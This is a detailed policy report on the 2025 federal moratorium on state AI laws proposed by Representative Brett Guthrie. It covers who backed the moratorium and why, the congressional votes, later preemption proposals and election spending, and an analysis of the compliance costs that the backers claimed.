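# Industry and policy support for the federal moratorium on state AI laws advanced by Brett Guthrie

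## What was the moratorium, and what became of it?

The moratorium was a proposal in the United States Congress that would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate artificial intelligence. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican and chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released it on 11 May 2025 as one subsection of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Business associations, technology investors and free-market think tanks supported it. The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it by a single vote. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. The White House and members of Congress have since proposed other ways to override state AI laws.

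Congress had passed no general AI law. In 2024 state legislatures passed more than 130 bills to regulate AI, while Congress passed four of the more than 220 its members proposed, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations*. The moratorium's backers call the result a patchwork, meaning that many differing state AI laws apply to the same product. Hendrix (2025) recounts in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, had proposed a "learning period" moratorium about a year earlier, in May 2024, modeled on a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access.

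Federal law preempts, or displaces, state law when the two conflict or when Congress says so. Usually Congress replaces the state rules with a single federal standard. Guthrie's proposal placed no duties on AI companies and only forbade enforcement of the states' rules, so wherever a state AI law was the sole protection, nothing would have applied until Congress acted or the ten years ran out. In *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper described preemption without any federal legislation on the subject as uncommon. States could still have passed AI laws, as Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, noted in her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, but she thought it unlikely that they would adopt laws they could not enforce.

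### What the text covered

The moratorium was subsection (c) of Section 43201. It barred states and localities from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The first two subsections gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI.

The moratorium defined its terms broadly. The House-passed text, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), defines an AI system as any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. It defines an automated decision system as any computational process, including statistical modeling, that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences or replaces a human decision. That definition could cover a landlord's rent-setting software or a lender's credit model, even if neither would ordinarily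 be called AI.

The exceptions were narrower than some accounts of them. A state law could qualify only if it met all of these conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as permitting, zoning and procurement in AI's favor.
- It put no substantive requirement on AI (on design, data handling or liability, for example), unless federal law imposed that requirement or a general law imposed it equally on comparable systems without AI.
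- Any fee or bond was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems without AI.

The House text joins the conditions with "and", so a state law must meet all of them to be exempt. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, paraphrased the earlier committee version with "or", which would make each condition an exception in its own right. The difference matters for an ordinary consumer protection law, which meets the second condition because it treats AI like everything else, but fails the first because its purpose is not to help AI companies. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and the moratorium's main defender in committee, said that states would remain free to use laws that do not target AI specifically. Under the House wording, that assurance depends on a court finding that a general law does not "regulate" AI. DLA Piper also found the text unclear on whether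 a state could, after the ten years ended, pursue conduct that occurred during them.

Guthrie's committee changed the wording before the House voted. The first version covered any law "regulating" AI. The revised one covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", a phrase that tied the ban to Congress's constitutional power over interstate trade. The revision also exempted any provision that carries a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would keep laws against child sexual abuse material enforceable.

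The moratorium would have stopped Colorado's AI Act, for example, which was due to take effect in February 2026. The act required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The new exemption would have spared a state law that makes it a crime to spread AI-generated sexual images of a real person. But the exemption depended on the kind of penalty, regardless of the harm. As Cantwell pointed out, a victim generally could not have enforced a right under state law to sue over the same image.

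### Guthrie's reasons

In committee, Guthrie argued that state laws could endanger the $500 million modernization project and that the moratorium would "protect the integrity of this project", a remark the IAPP quoted from Politico. He also called a patchwork of state laws unworkable for an industry that operates across state lines, citing data centers that draw power from another state.

By late June he was emphasizing China more. Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (2025) covers a lunch speech in which he said that the United States had the brains and the capital to win, and needed energy and "the right regulatory structure". He did not insist on ten years, saying the ban had to last only long enough for his committee to write a federal standard. He assured critics, "We're not going to substitute something with nothing." Obernolte had said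 much the same in May. But Section 43201 of the bill set no deadline for a federal standard and had no clause to end the ban once Congress passed one.

### The votes

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and an ordinary bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Budget reconciliation offered a way around that because it lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. But under the Byrd Rule, any senator can object to a provision in such a bill that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its policy aim. If the presiding officer upholds the objection, the provision needs 60 votes to survive. A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws looked like policy, and the National Conference of State Legislatures told Congress that it broke the rule. Obernolte answered that the section existed to spend $500 million and that the moratorium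 was a "necessary term and condition" of spending it.

*Full Committee Markup* (2025), the committee's action sheet, shows that the committee voted on the bill in parts. The communications part, which contained the moratorium, passed 29-24 after an amendment by Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey to delete the moratorium failed 24-29. Most accounts give the 29-24 count, but The Markup gave 30-24, which was the count in the later vote on the health part.

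The whole bill then failed in the House Budget Committee on 16 May, before Republican leaders revived it. The Rules Committee rejected another attempt to strike the moratorium, and on 22 May the House passed the bill 215-214. The vote is weak evidence of what members thought of state AI laws, since taxes and spending dominated the debate.

Senate Republicans rewrote the provision to satisfy the Byrd Rule. Their text of 5 June made the moratorium a condition of money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a federal fund for building internet networks. On 21 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, ruled that it complied. Under this version, a state willing to forgo the money could go on enforcing its laws. By the time of the final vote, Insurance Journal (2025) reported, the Senate version would only have kept states that regulate AI from drawing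 on a new $500 million fund. A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) opposed to the moratorium told Senate leaders that many states would decline so small a sum, "leaving the patchwork intact". The text was apparently vague enough that the coalition also complained, in the same letter, that states which took the new money might be risking their original broadband grants.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had doubted the moratorium from the start. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act to protect performers from AI copies of their voices. In the last days of June, she and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the provision's leading Senate supporter, agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted child safety laws, among others. A law qualified for the exemption only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The coalition objected that laws written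 to deal with AI would burden it by design, so the laws Blackburn wanted to save would be the most likely to fail the test.

The deal collapsed within days. Blackburn said in a statement to MeriTalk that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act. Her objection was to blocking state laws without replacing them, which leaves room for preemption through federal rules. She joined Cantwell and two other senators on an amendment to remove the moratorium, and it passed 99-1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Even Cruz voted for the amendment, so the margin was wider than the opposition to the idea itself.

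### After July 2025

Republicans tried again in the autumn, but *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) described an effort still seeking support. The language never made it into the annual defense bill. In December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order. The order could not repeal state laws, so it directed federal agencies to work against them. The Justice Department formed a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, the department was the only agency to carry out its part of the order by the March deadline. The order also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money, reviving the Senate's tactic from the previous summer. The order did little to deter states, and six months later they were "increasingly" regulating AI, ABC News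 reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page legislative framework, asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", as quoted in Axios's *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026). States would keep their general laws, their zoning powers over data centers and control of their own purchasing, but they could not regulate AI development or penalize developers for what third parties do with their products. Guthrie endorsed the framework the same day in a joint statement with House leaders, according to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* (2026).

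A detailed text followed on 4 June, when Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Within that narrower scope it is stricter than the moratorium, because states could not even "establish" such laws, as The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* shows. Unlike Guthrie's text, it also imposes federal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group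 Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objected that the draft would turn a floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling.

Guthrie has spoken favorably of this draft but has not committed to it. On 1 July he said that Congress needed a workable framework before the end of the year and that the bipartisan proposal could be a good starting point (Whitford, 2026, *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*). Later that month House members introduced a separate bill, drawn from the draft, on audits and transparency reports for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. By mid-September no AI bill had enough support to advance (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). At that point Cantwell opposed preemption under any weak federal standard, and Trump opposed any new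 restrictions on AI companies.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027, when a Democrat will replace Guthrie as committee chair. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change in control but thinks a federal standard is possible. A bill creating one would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees that constraint as an opening for light regulation. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general preemption of state AI laws.

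## Who backed the moratorium, and what did each want?

Business associations supported the moratorium most plainly, writing to the Senate in June 2025 to ask for the full ten years. In March, two months before Guthrie released his text, OpenAI and Google had asked for preemption only of state rules on frontier models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted Congress to regulate how companies build AI and the states to police how people use it. Free-market think tanks had come up with the idea of a pause, but by January 2026 many of them were asking Congress to preempt only "certain" state laws, for a period they did not specify.

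### Business associations

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's largest business lobby, published a joint letter to Senate leaders on 9 June supporting a ten-year moratorium on "AI-specific" state and local rules. About 185 organizations signed it, nearly all state and local chambers of commerce, including two from Kentucky. Only six were national bodies: the Chamber and associations of career colleges, oil producers, meat companies, wholesalers and food equipment makers. The only technology group was the Oklahoma Technology Alliance. Support therefore extended well beyond the AI industry, although a local chamber's signature does not show that its members had ever had to comply with a state AI law.

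The Chamber argued that one state's rules restrict what customers in other states can buy, because companies want to sell a single national product and build it to satisfy the states that regulate. It said a moratorium would give Congress time to "consider and, as necessary, adopt tailored regulations". Under the phrase "as necessary", Congress could adopt none. The Chamber also described the moratorium as narrower than it was by calling the targeted rules "AI-specific", since some general laws could have fallen under it too.

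On 27 June, four days before the Senate vote, U.S. Black Chambers (2025) and six other small-business groups, including the U.S. Hispanic Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association, asked Congress to keep the moratorium. Senate Republicans had by then made the ban a condition of federal funding, but the groups still described it as a ten-year moratorium on state legislation. They expected more from Washington afterwards than the Chamber did, asking for "clear standards" and "scalable guardrails" that a small firm could follow. They also noted that states could still fund research, teach people about AI and develop voluntary standards.

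NetChoice, a technology association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, urged the Senate to pass the moratorium, calling it a "temporary pause". It would last ten years, a long time in a field where ChatGPT was less than three years old. NetChoice said the federal government would use the time to develop a comprehensive national approach, but the moratorium did not require it to.

The largest companies also lobbied Congress directly. Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to a count by Issue One, a nonpartisan group that tracks money in politics, reported by Quartz. That sum covers all their federal lobbying, so it does not show how much they spent on the moratorium.

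### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its planned AI strategy should include. In OpenAI's response on 13 March, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, overseen by the Commerce Department. Companies would share what they knew about their models' capabilities and risks. In return they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules "that focus on frontier model security".

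Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and made them liable for some catastrophic harms. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it in 2024, so OpenAI was asking for protection from future bills of that kind. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

This was a much smaller request than the moratorium. It would have left Colorado's AI Act in force, since that law concerns discrimination rather than frontier model security. Companies outside the partnership would have remained subject to every state law. To justify the request, Lehane cited 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year, but he asked for relief from only one category of them.

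The exchange also favored the companies. Developers must follow state laws, but Lehane called the federal partnership "purely voluntary" and proposed no minimum safety duties for the companies that joined. A developer could have traded binding state rules for cooperation on terms that the government and the companies had not yet settled.

OpenAI made the offer again after the moratorium failed. In a second submission to the White House on 27 October, Lehane (2025) asked for preemption of state laws on frontier model "security and safety" for companies that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. He said states could still try out policies on AI literacy, workforce training, and child and teen safety, which put OpenAI closer to Blackburn than to Guthrie on child safety.

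In its response to the White House, Google similarly asked for federal policy to preempt "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. That description doesn't cover state rules on how landlords or employers use AI.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in The New York Times in June 2025 that a ten-year ban was too blunt, and he asked Congress for a federal transparency standard. The company was open to some preemption, however. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and The Next Web reported that it would override some state laws. Unlike the moratorium, the bill would also let the federal government block a model if it could show a court an imminent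 catastrophic risk. After safety advocates objected that the bill was too weak, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Andreessen Horowitz

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI startups and lobbies for startups and small technology companies, which it calls Little Tech. It has the most developed theory of how to divide AI regulation between Congress and the states. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, set it out in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (2025), three months before the moratorium appeared. Under his proposal, Congress would set the rules on how companies design and build AI models and how the models perform. It would also decide who is liable for AI content and for infringing intellectual property. States would enforce their consumer protection, civil rights, criminal and antitrust laws against people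 who misuse AI, and would keep their usual control over matters such as insurance and business registration.

He justified the split partly on constitutional grounds, because Congress regulates trade among the states, and partly on cost. He argued that a large company can assign lawyers and engineers to each new state law, while some startups have no full-time lawyer.

Guthrie's text did not follow this division. It covered state laws on both the use and development of AI, and it set no federal rules on development. Under Perault's scheme, for example, a state could address racial bias in AI hiring software, because that harm arises from use. The moratorium would have stopped the state from enforcing a law that required employers to check for such bias.

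In *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, an a16z podcast from autumn 2025, the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, discussed the belief that the moratorium would have prohibited all state law for ten years. He was "not sure we would necessarily completely agree" with such a policy, but said that people had misread the text. He was right that the moratorium had exceptions, but it would still have stopped most state laws written specifically for AI, including those on harmful uses that his firm says states should police.

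McCune was not entirely consistent about the dividing line either. He said the firm wanted a federal framework for models "and hopefully how the models can be used", which would give Congress some of what Perault assigns to the states. In its proposals to Congress that December, the firm returned to the original division, writing that states should be able to "enforce their own criminal and civil laws to prohibit harmful uses" (quoted in The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz*). It also proposed some federal rules, including one requiring children under 13 to have a parent's permission to use AI.

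The distinction between AI development and use has outlasted the moratorium. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft draws it much as Perault had suggested, although the draft's preemption would expire after three years and Perault had given no end date.

### Think tanks and the learning period

Thierer proposed his "learning period" a year before Guthrie took up the idea. In between, a bipartisan House task force on AI, co-chaired by Obernolte, discussed a moratorium in its December 2024 report. In Perault's summary of the option, states would hold off on AI laws while policymakers and researchers gathered data on the costs and benefits of AI and of regulating it. He saw it as a way to set a national approach early without ruling out state laws later.

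A nationwide pause would make half of that learning harder. Researchers can estimate what an AI law costs, and whether it protects anyone, by comparing states that enforce one with states that do not, but a pause would leave no enforcing states to compare. Perault himself praises states as "laboratories" for policy. The backers could reply that Europe would still provide evidence about regulation, though under a different legal system.

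The 1998 law on internet taxes, which Thierer uses as a model, also raises doubts about how temporary a pause would be. Congress first passed the law for only three years, but kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016.

After the Senate vote, the think tanks asked for less. On 28 January 2026 Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group that the Koch brothers founded, sent Congress a letter with 43 signers. *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked for "a targeted federal approach" that would temporarily preempt "certain" state laws specific to AI. Thierer signed for R Street. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a dozen state-level groups and the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, also signed. So did the technology trade associations NetChoice, the Consumer Technology Association and the Computer & Communications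 Industry Association.

The number of signers somewhat overstates how many independent organizations agreed. The LIBRE Initiative and Concerned Veterans for America, for example, belong to the same political network as Americans for Prosperity. The Cato Institute, a prominent libertarian think tank, did not sign, but that alone does not show that it disagreed.

The coalition had evidently listened to the objections of 2025. It said that it did not want to leave AI unregulated and that existing laws would continue to apply while Congress wrote a national framework. But it did not specify a number of years or name any state law that Congress should preempt. A member of Congress could read the letter as support for a three-year limit on state rules for frontier models, or for a ban almost as broad as Guthrie's. That vagueness probably helped 43 organizations agree, but it left open what would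 protect people in the meantime, the question that had divided Blackburn and Cruz.

The main proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | State laws covered | Duration | What would apply instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guthrie's moratorium, May 2025 | Laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems | Ten years | No new federal rules |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, June 2025 | "AI-specific" rules | Ten years | Federal rules "as necessary" |
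| Lehane for OpenAI, March 2025 | Rules on frontier model security, for companies in the federal partnership | Not stated | A voluntary partnership |
| Perault for Andreessen Horowitz, February 2025 | Rules on how companies design and build models | Not stated | Federal law on the same subjects |
| Americans for Prosperity and 42 others, January 2026 | "Certain" AI-specific laws | Temporary, length not stated | Existing laws, then a national framework |

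### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

McCune blamed the moratorium's failure mainly on poor organization among its supporters. He said one or two Republican senators were enough to defeat the provision because the tax and spending bill could attract no Democratic votes. His firm responded in part by donating to Leading the Future, a super PAC that launched in August 2025. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws.

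Venture capitalists and an OpenAI executive supplied much of the money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had each given $12.5 million by January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), and a total of $25 million by the election, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. NOTUS (2026) also lists the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity among the main donors.

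Published totals for the network vary because they cover different things. Leading the Future told NOTUS that it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, including money raised by affiliated nonprofits. The election filings that Bloomberg Government examined show $50.8 million for the super PAC and its affiliates.

Anthropic backed the other side. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a rival network that supports stronger safeguards, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

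Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported in March that Leading the Future had planned to spend $125 million on the midterms. Its recorded campaign spending was far lower. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counts $27.9 million from super PACs on the industry's side up to 6 November, compared with $44.4 million from groups that favor stricter rules. The campaign for national preemption was therefore well funded, but its opponents spent more on the races.

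The most expensive race was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June. The super PAC Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for developers of frontier models. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not gain an obvious ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

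After that the network grew cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats that its candidates were likely to win anyway. Gage identifies three competitive races that it entered, and it lost all of them:

- In South Carolina's Senate race, Darline Graham, a Republican, lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million, while Gage found $3.2 million in federal records.
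- In Montana's 1st District, Aaron Flint lost despite about $590,000 from the network's Republican arm.
- In North Carolina's 1st District, Laurie Buckhout lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. The network had spent $509,000 to help her win the primary, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

Its wins in safe seats are weak evidence of its influence. The three losses are also weak evidence that voters rejected preemption, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night and all three losing candidates were Republicans. Public First supported Democrats and Republicans for the same reason, but its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, so party explains these results better than AI policy does.

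Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those measures concerned land, power and water, and a voter could oppose a nearby data center without having a view on whether Congress should override state AI laws.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future did not concede this, telling Politico in a statement quoted by Gage that it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that "2028 will show who actually cares". It finished the 2026 campaign with just over $20 million in the bank.

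## Would many state laws cost what the backers say?

Complying with many different state AI laws could take a large share of a small company's revenue. But the backers never measured that cost. They relied mainly on counts of bills, a survey of business owners' worries and a study of a European privacy law. California's and New York's laws on frontier models put their main duties on the largest developers. Colorado's law applied much more broadly, but the state replaced it before it took effect.

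### How the costs add up

Some of the cost of complying with an AI law is the same no matter how much a company sells. Lawyers have to read the law, engineers have to test the product, and someone has to write the disclosures or pay an auditor. If another state passes a different law, the company has to repeat part of that work. A large company can spread the expense over more sales, so a small one pays a larger share of its revenue. Richards (2025), a policy director at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called this "a tax on mom-and-pop shops".

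A company's compliance costs depend on how much the state laws differ. In a hypothetical example, one state's rules cost a company $100,000 to meet. If nine more states pass similar rules and each adds 10% of that sum, the company pays $190,000 in total. If each of the ten states requires entirely separate work costing $100,000, it pays $1 million.

| Invented case | Cost | Share of $2 million revenue | Share of $2 billion revenue |
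|---|---|---|---|
| One state | $100,000 | 5% | 0.005% |
| Ten states with similar rules | $190,000 | 9.5% | 0.0095% |
| Ten states with unrelated rules | $1 million | 50% | 0.05% |

Ten unrelated laws could put the small company out of business but would barely affect the large one. But a single law costs the small company 5% of its revenue, and a federal law with the same duties would cost it as much. A national standard saves only the added cost of complying with requirements that differ between states.

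The lower total is often closer to the true cost if companies build one national product to satisfy the states that regulate, as the Chamber told the Senate they do. Such a company does most of its compliance work once, for the strictest state. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an article for Andreessen Horowitz, complain that a developer cannot limit a safety disclosure or an audit to its business in one state, because the laws cover the model's development as a whole. If that is right, the same audit could often serve several states.

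Companies would still have to repeat some work for each state. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), states define frontier models, generative AI and chatbots differently, so a company may need a lawyer in each state just to learn whether a law applies to it. Contradictory laws would be worse, since no single product could satisfy them all. In Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), Perault asked how a startup could follow a California law that "might conflict" with one in Texas, but he did not name two provisions that conflict.

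### How many laws bind companies

OpenAI cited 781 state AI bills in March 2025, and the Chamber counted more than 1,000 by June, though most bills never become law. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), the lawyer Oliver Roberts warned that companies could face "50 different AI safety standards".

Many of the bills also had little to do with private companies. The National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 1,033 AI bills in 2025. In the Future of Privacy Forum's breakdown of that list, 12.5% concerned government use of AI, 10.6% education and 6% studies. Only 10.5% were classed as private-sector use, but that understates the share that would affect business, because another 13.3% concerned health care, where a rule may bind private hospitals and insurers.

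*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, cites a full-year count of 1,136 bills. States enacted 136 of them, and 26 of those directly regulated AI companies. The Future of Privacy Forum counted only bills that could affect private developers or users of AI. It found 210, of which 20 had passed by the autumn, including some that still needed a governor's signature. PYMNTS (2025) reported about 450 bills aimed at private actors. Researchers disagree about how many bills were relevant, but the two counts of new laws that bind companies are both below 30.

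Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed the bills for *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*. He judged that about 40% were not really about AI, and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on developers. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thought only a few dozen were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). His estimate is more telling because the administration he served wanted to override state AI laws.

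Adler's figure leaves out companies that use AI without developing it, a group that includes most small businesses. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, points out that many bills apply to such companies in specific sectors, such as housing, employment and insurance. A small landlord who screens tenants with software might never have to think about frontier models but could still need advice on a housing law.

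State AI laws also accumulate. Hayden examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 of them, across 12 states, set rules for developers or users of AI. That count is probably low, since the same memo lists 69 consumer protection laws in 28 states. Legislatures were considering more than 1,500 further bills in 2026, according to one tally in *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump’s opposition to state-level laws*. The moratorium would have lasted until 2035, so its backers could reasonably worry about future laws as well as existing ones. But they based their forecast on all the bills, when they should have started from the few that pass and bind companies.

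### What small businesses told the Chamber

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the Senate that 25% of small business owners were not using AI because of legal or compliance concerns. The figure comes from its *Empowering Small Business* (2024), an online survey of 1,100 businesses with fewer than 250 employees. But the Chamber asked that question only of businesses that did not use AI. Since 40% of the sample said they used generative AI, a quarter of the rest is about 15% of all the small businesses surveyed.

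The 25% who cited "legal or compliance issues" also did not necessarily avoid AI because of state laws. Respondents could give more than one reason, and the phrase might refer to copyright or client confidentiality. More respondents, 31%, said they did not know enough about AI, and the same share did not see how it would help.

In a survey question that bears more directly on the patchwork, the Chamber asked owners whether they worried that "different state laws on privacy, AI, and technology" outside their home state would raise their compliance and litigation costs, and 51% agreed. The question combined AI with privacy, on which many states already had laws, so some of those owners may not have been thinking of AI laws.

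Worry was higher in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2025), which surveyed 3,870 businesses. In that survey, 65% agreed with the same statement, and the share who expected AI rules to raise their legal or compliance costs rose from 19% to 31%. The Chamber collected these answers in June 2025, while it was campaigning for the moratorium and the subject was in the news.

Neither survey measured what any business had spent on complying with a state AI law. Worry about these laws can still hurt a business if its owner avoids a useful tool because she cannot tell whether a law applies. In 2024 the Chamber emphasized that only 30% of businesses felt "very well prepared" for rules on disclosure, risk assessment and human oversight, but another 38% felt fairly well prepared, for a total of 68%.

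### The comparison with Europe's privacy law

Perault and Ramaswamy cited a measured cost from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the European Union began enforcing in 2018. They wrote that the law cut small companies' profits by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%.

The figures appear to come from *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, a 2022 working paper by Chen, Frey and Presidente. It compares companies' profits before and after 2018, according to how much of their industry's output went to Europe. Profits at exposed companies fell by 8% on average, and by about four percentage points more at technology companies with fewer than 500 employees. The 12% figure therefore applies to small technology companies. Among companies in general, profits fell only about one percentage point more at small companies than at large ones.

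Two of the researchers, Frey and Presidente, had published a revised version in a journal, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (2024), eighteen months before Perault and Ramaswamy's article appeared. The revised paper left European companies out of its main sample and measured exposure by sales to European households. It found that profits fell by 2.1% at the technology companies most exposed to the law, with no significant effect across all the industries studied. The effect on technology companies was no longer statistically significant from 2019, which suggests that much of the cost came from one-time changes such as new computer systems.

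The 2.1% can't simply replace the 12%, because it covers technology companies of every size and uses a different measure of exposure. Frey and Presidente still concluded that smaller companies had borne most of the burden, but they urged caution because their data overrepresent large companies. They found that small companies lost about two points more than large ones when they measured size by number of employees, but found no difference when they measured it by sales. They also did not call the link between the law and profits causal.

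Other research suggests that the costs are real but mostly modest. Koski and Valmari, in *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, found that profit margins at data-intensive European companies grew 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than at their American counterparts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which companies cut the data they stored by 26%, but their total production costs rose only 0.1% to 0.6%. It also describes the heavier burden on small companies as the most reliable finding in this research.

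The European evidence partly supports the backers' claim that compliance burdens small companies most. It is little help in judging the effects of a patchwork of laws, because the GDPR is one law for the whole European Union, much like the single national standard the backers wanted. If small companies struggled under a uniform law, a single standard alone would not protect them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies.

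### California, New York and Colorado

California and New York did roughly that in their laws on frontier models. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required major developers such as OpenAI to explain how they would limit catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in November 2026. In the invented example, the company with $2 million in revenue would have no duties under the New York law.

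Perault and Ramaswamy were writing about an earlier version of the RAISE Act, before the governor signed it. That version covered developers based on how much they spent training a model, which made it easier to argue that a startup might one day be covered.

Other California rules also apply to smaller companies. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) describes requirements, starting in 2026, for companies to disclose information about their training data and provide ways to detect AI-generated content. It describes the duty to plan for catastrophic risks as applying only to major developers, but mentions no such limit for these requirements.

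Colorado's AI Act, SB 205, was the backers' best example. It covered employers and other users of AI as well as developers. Users had to document impact assessments, working out in advance how a system might discriminate. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the law but later pressed for major changes and supported a federal moratorium. The legislature delayed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, then replaced the law.

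The replacement drops many of the original requirements in favor of transparency and consumer rights, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). It also covers more kinds of software, and Goodwin expects its liability rules to push companies toward safeguards much like the old ones. Compliance may therefore not be much cheaper. The original never took effect, so nobody can measure its cost in practice, and Perault and Ramaswamy gave no estimate.

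Both sides can cite this history as evidence. Colorado responded to complaints about cost without an order from Congress, as supporters of state experiments would hope. But a company that had prepared early for SB 205 had to pay its lawyers to redo the work.

Perault and Ramaswamy quote an official estimate for AB 1018, a California bill that would have required performance evaluations and outside audits of automated decision systems. A legislative committee's fiscal summary listed the cost to local government agencies as unknown, but "possibly in the hundreds of millions of dollars annually statewide". It did not estimate what private companies would pay. Still, the summary suggests broad audit rules can be expensive for organizations that use AI but don't develop it.

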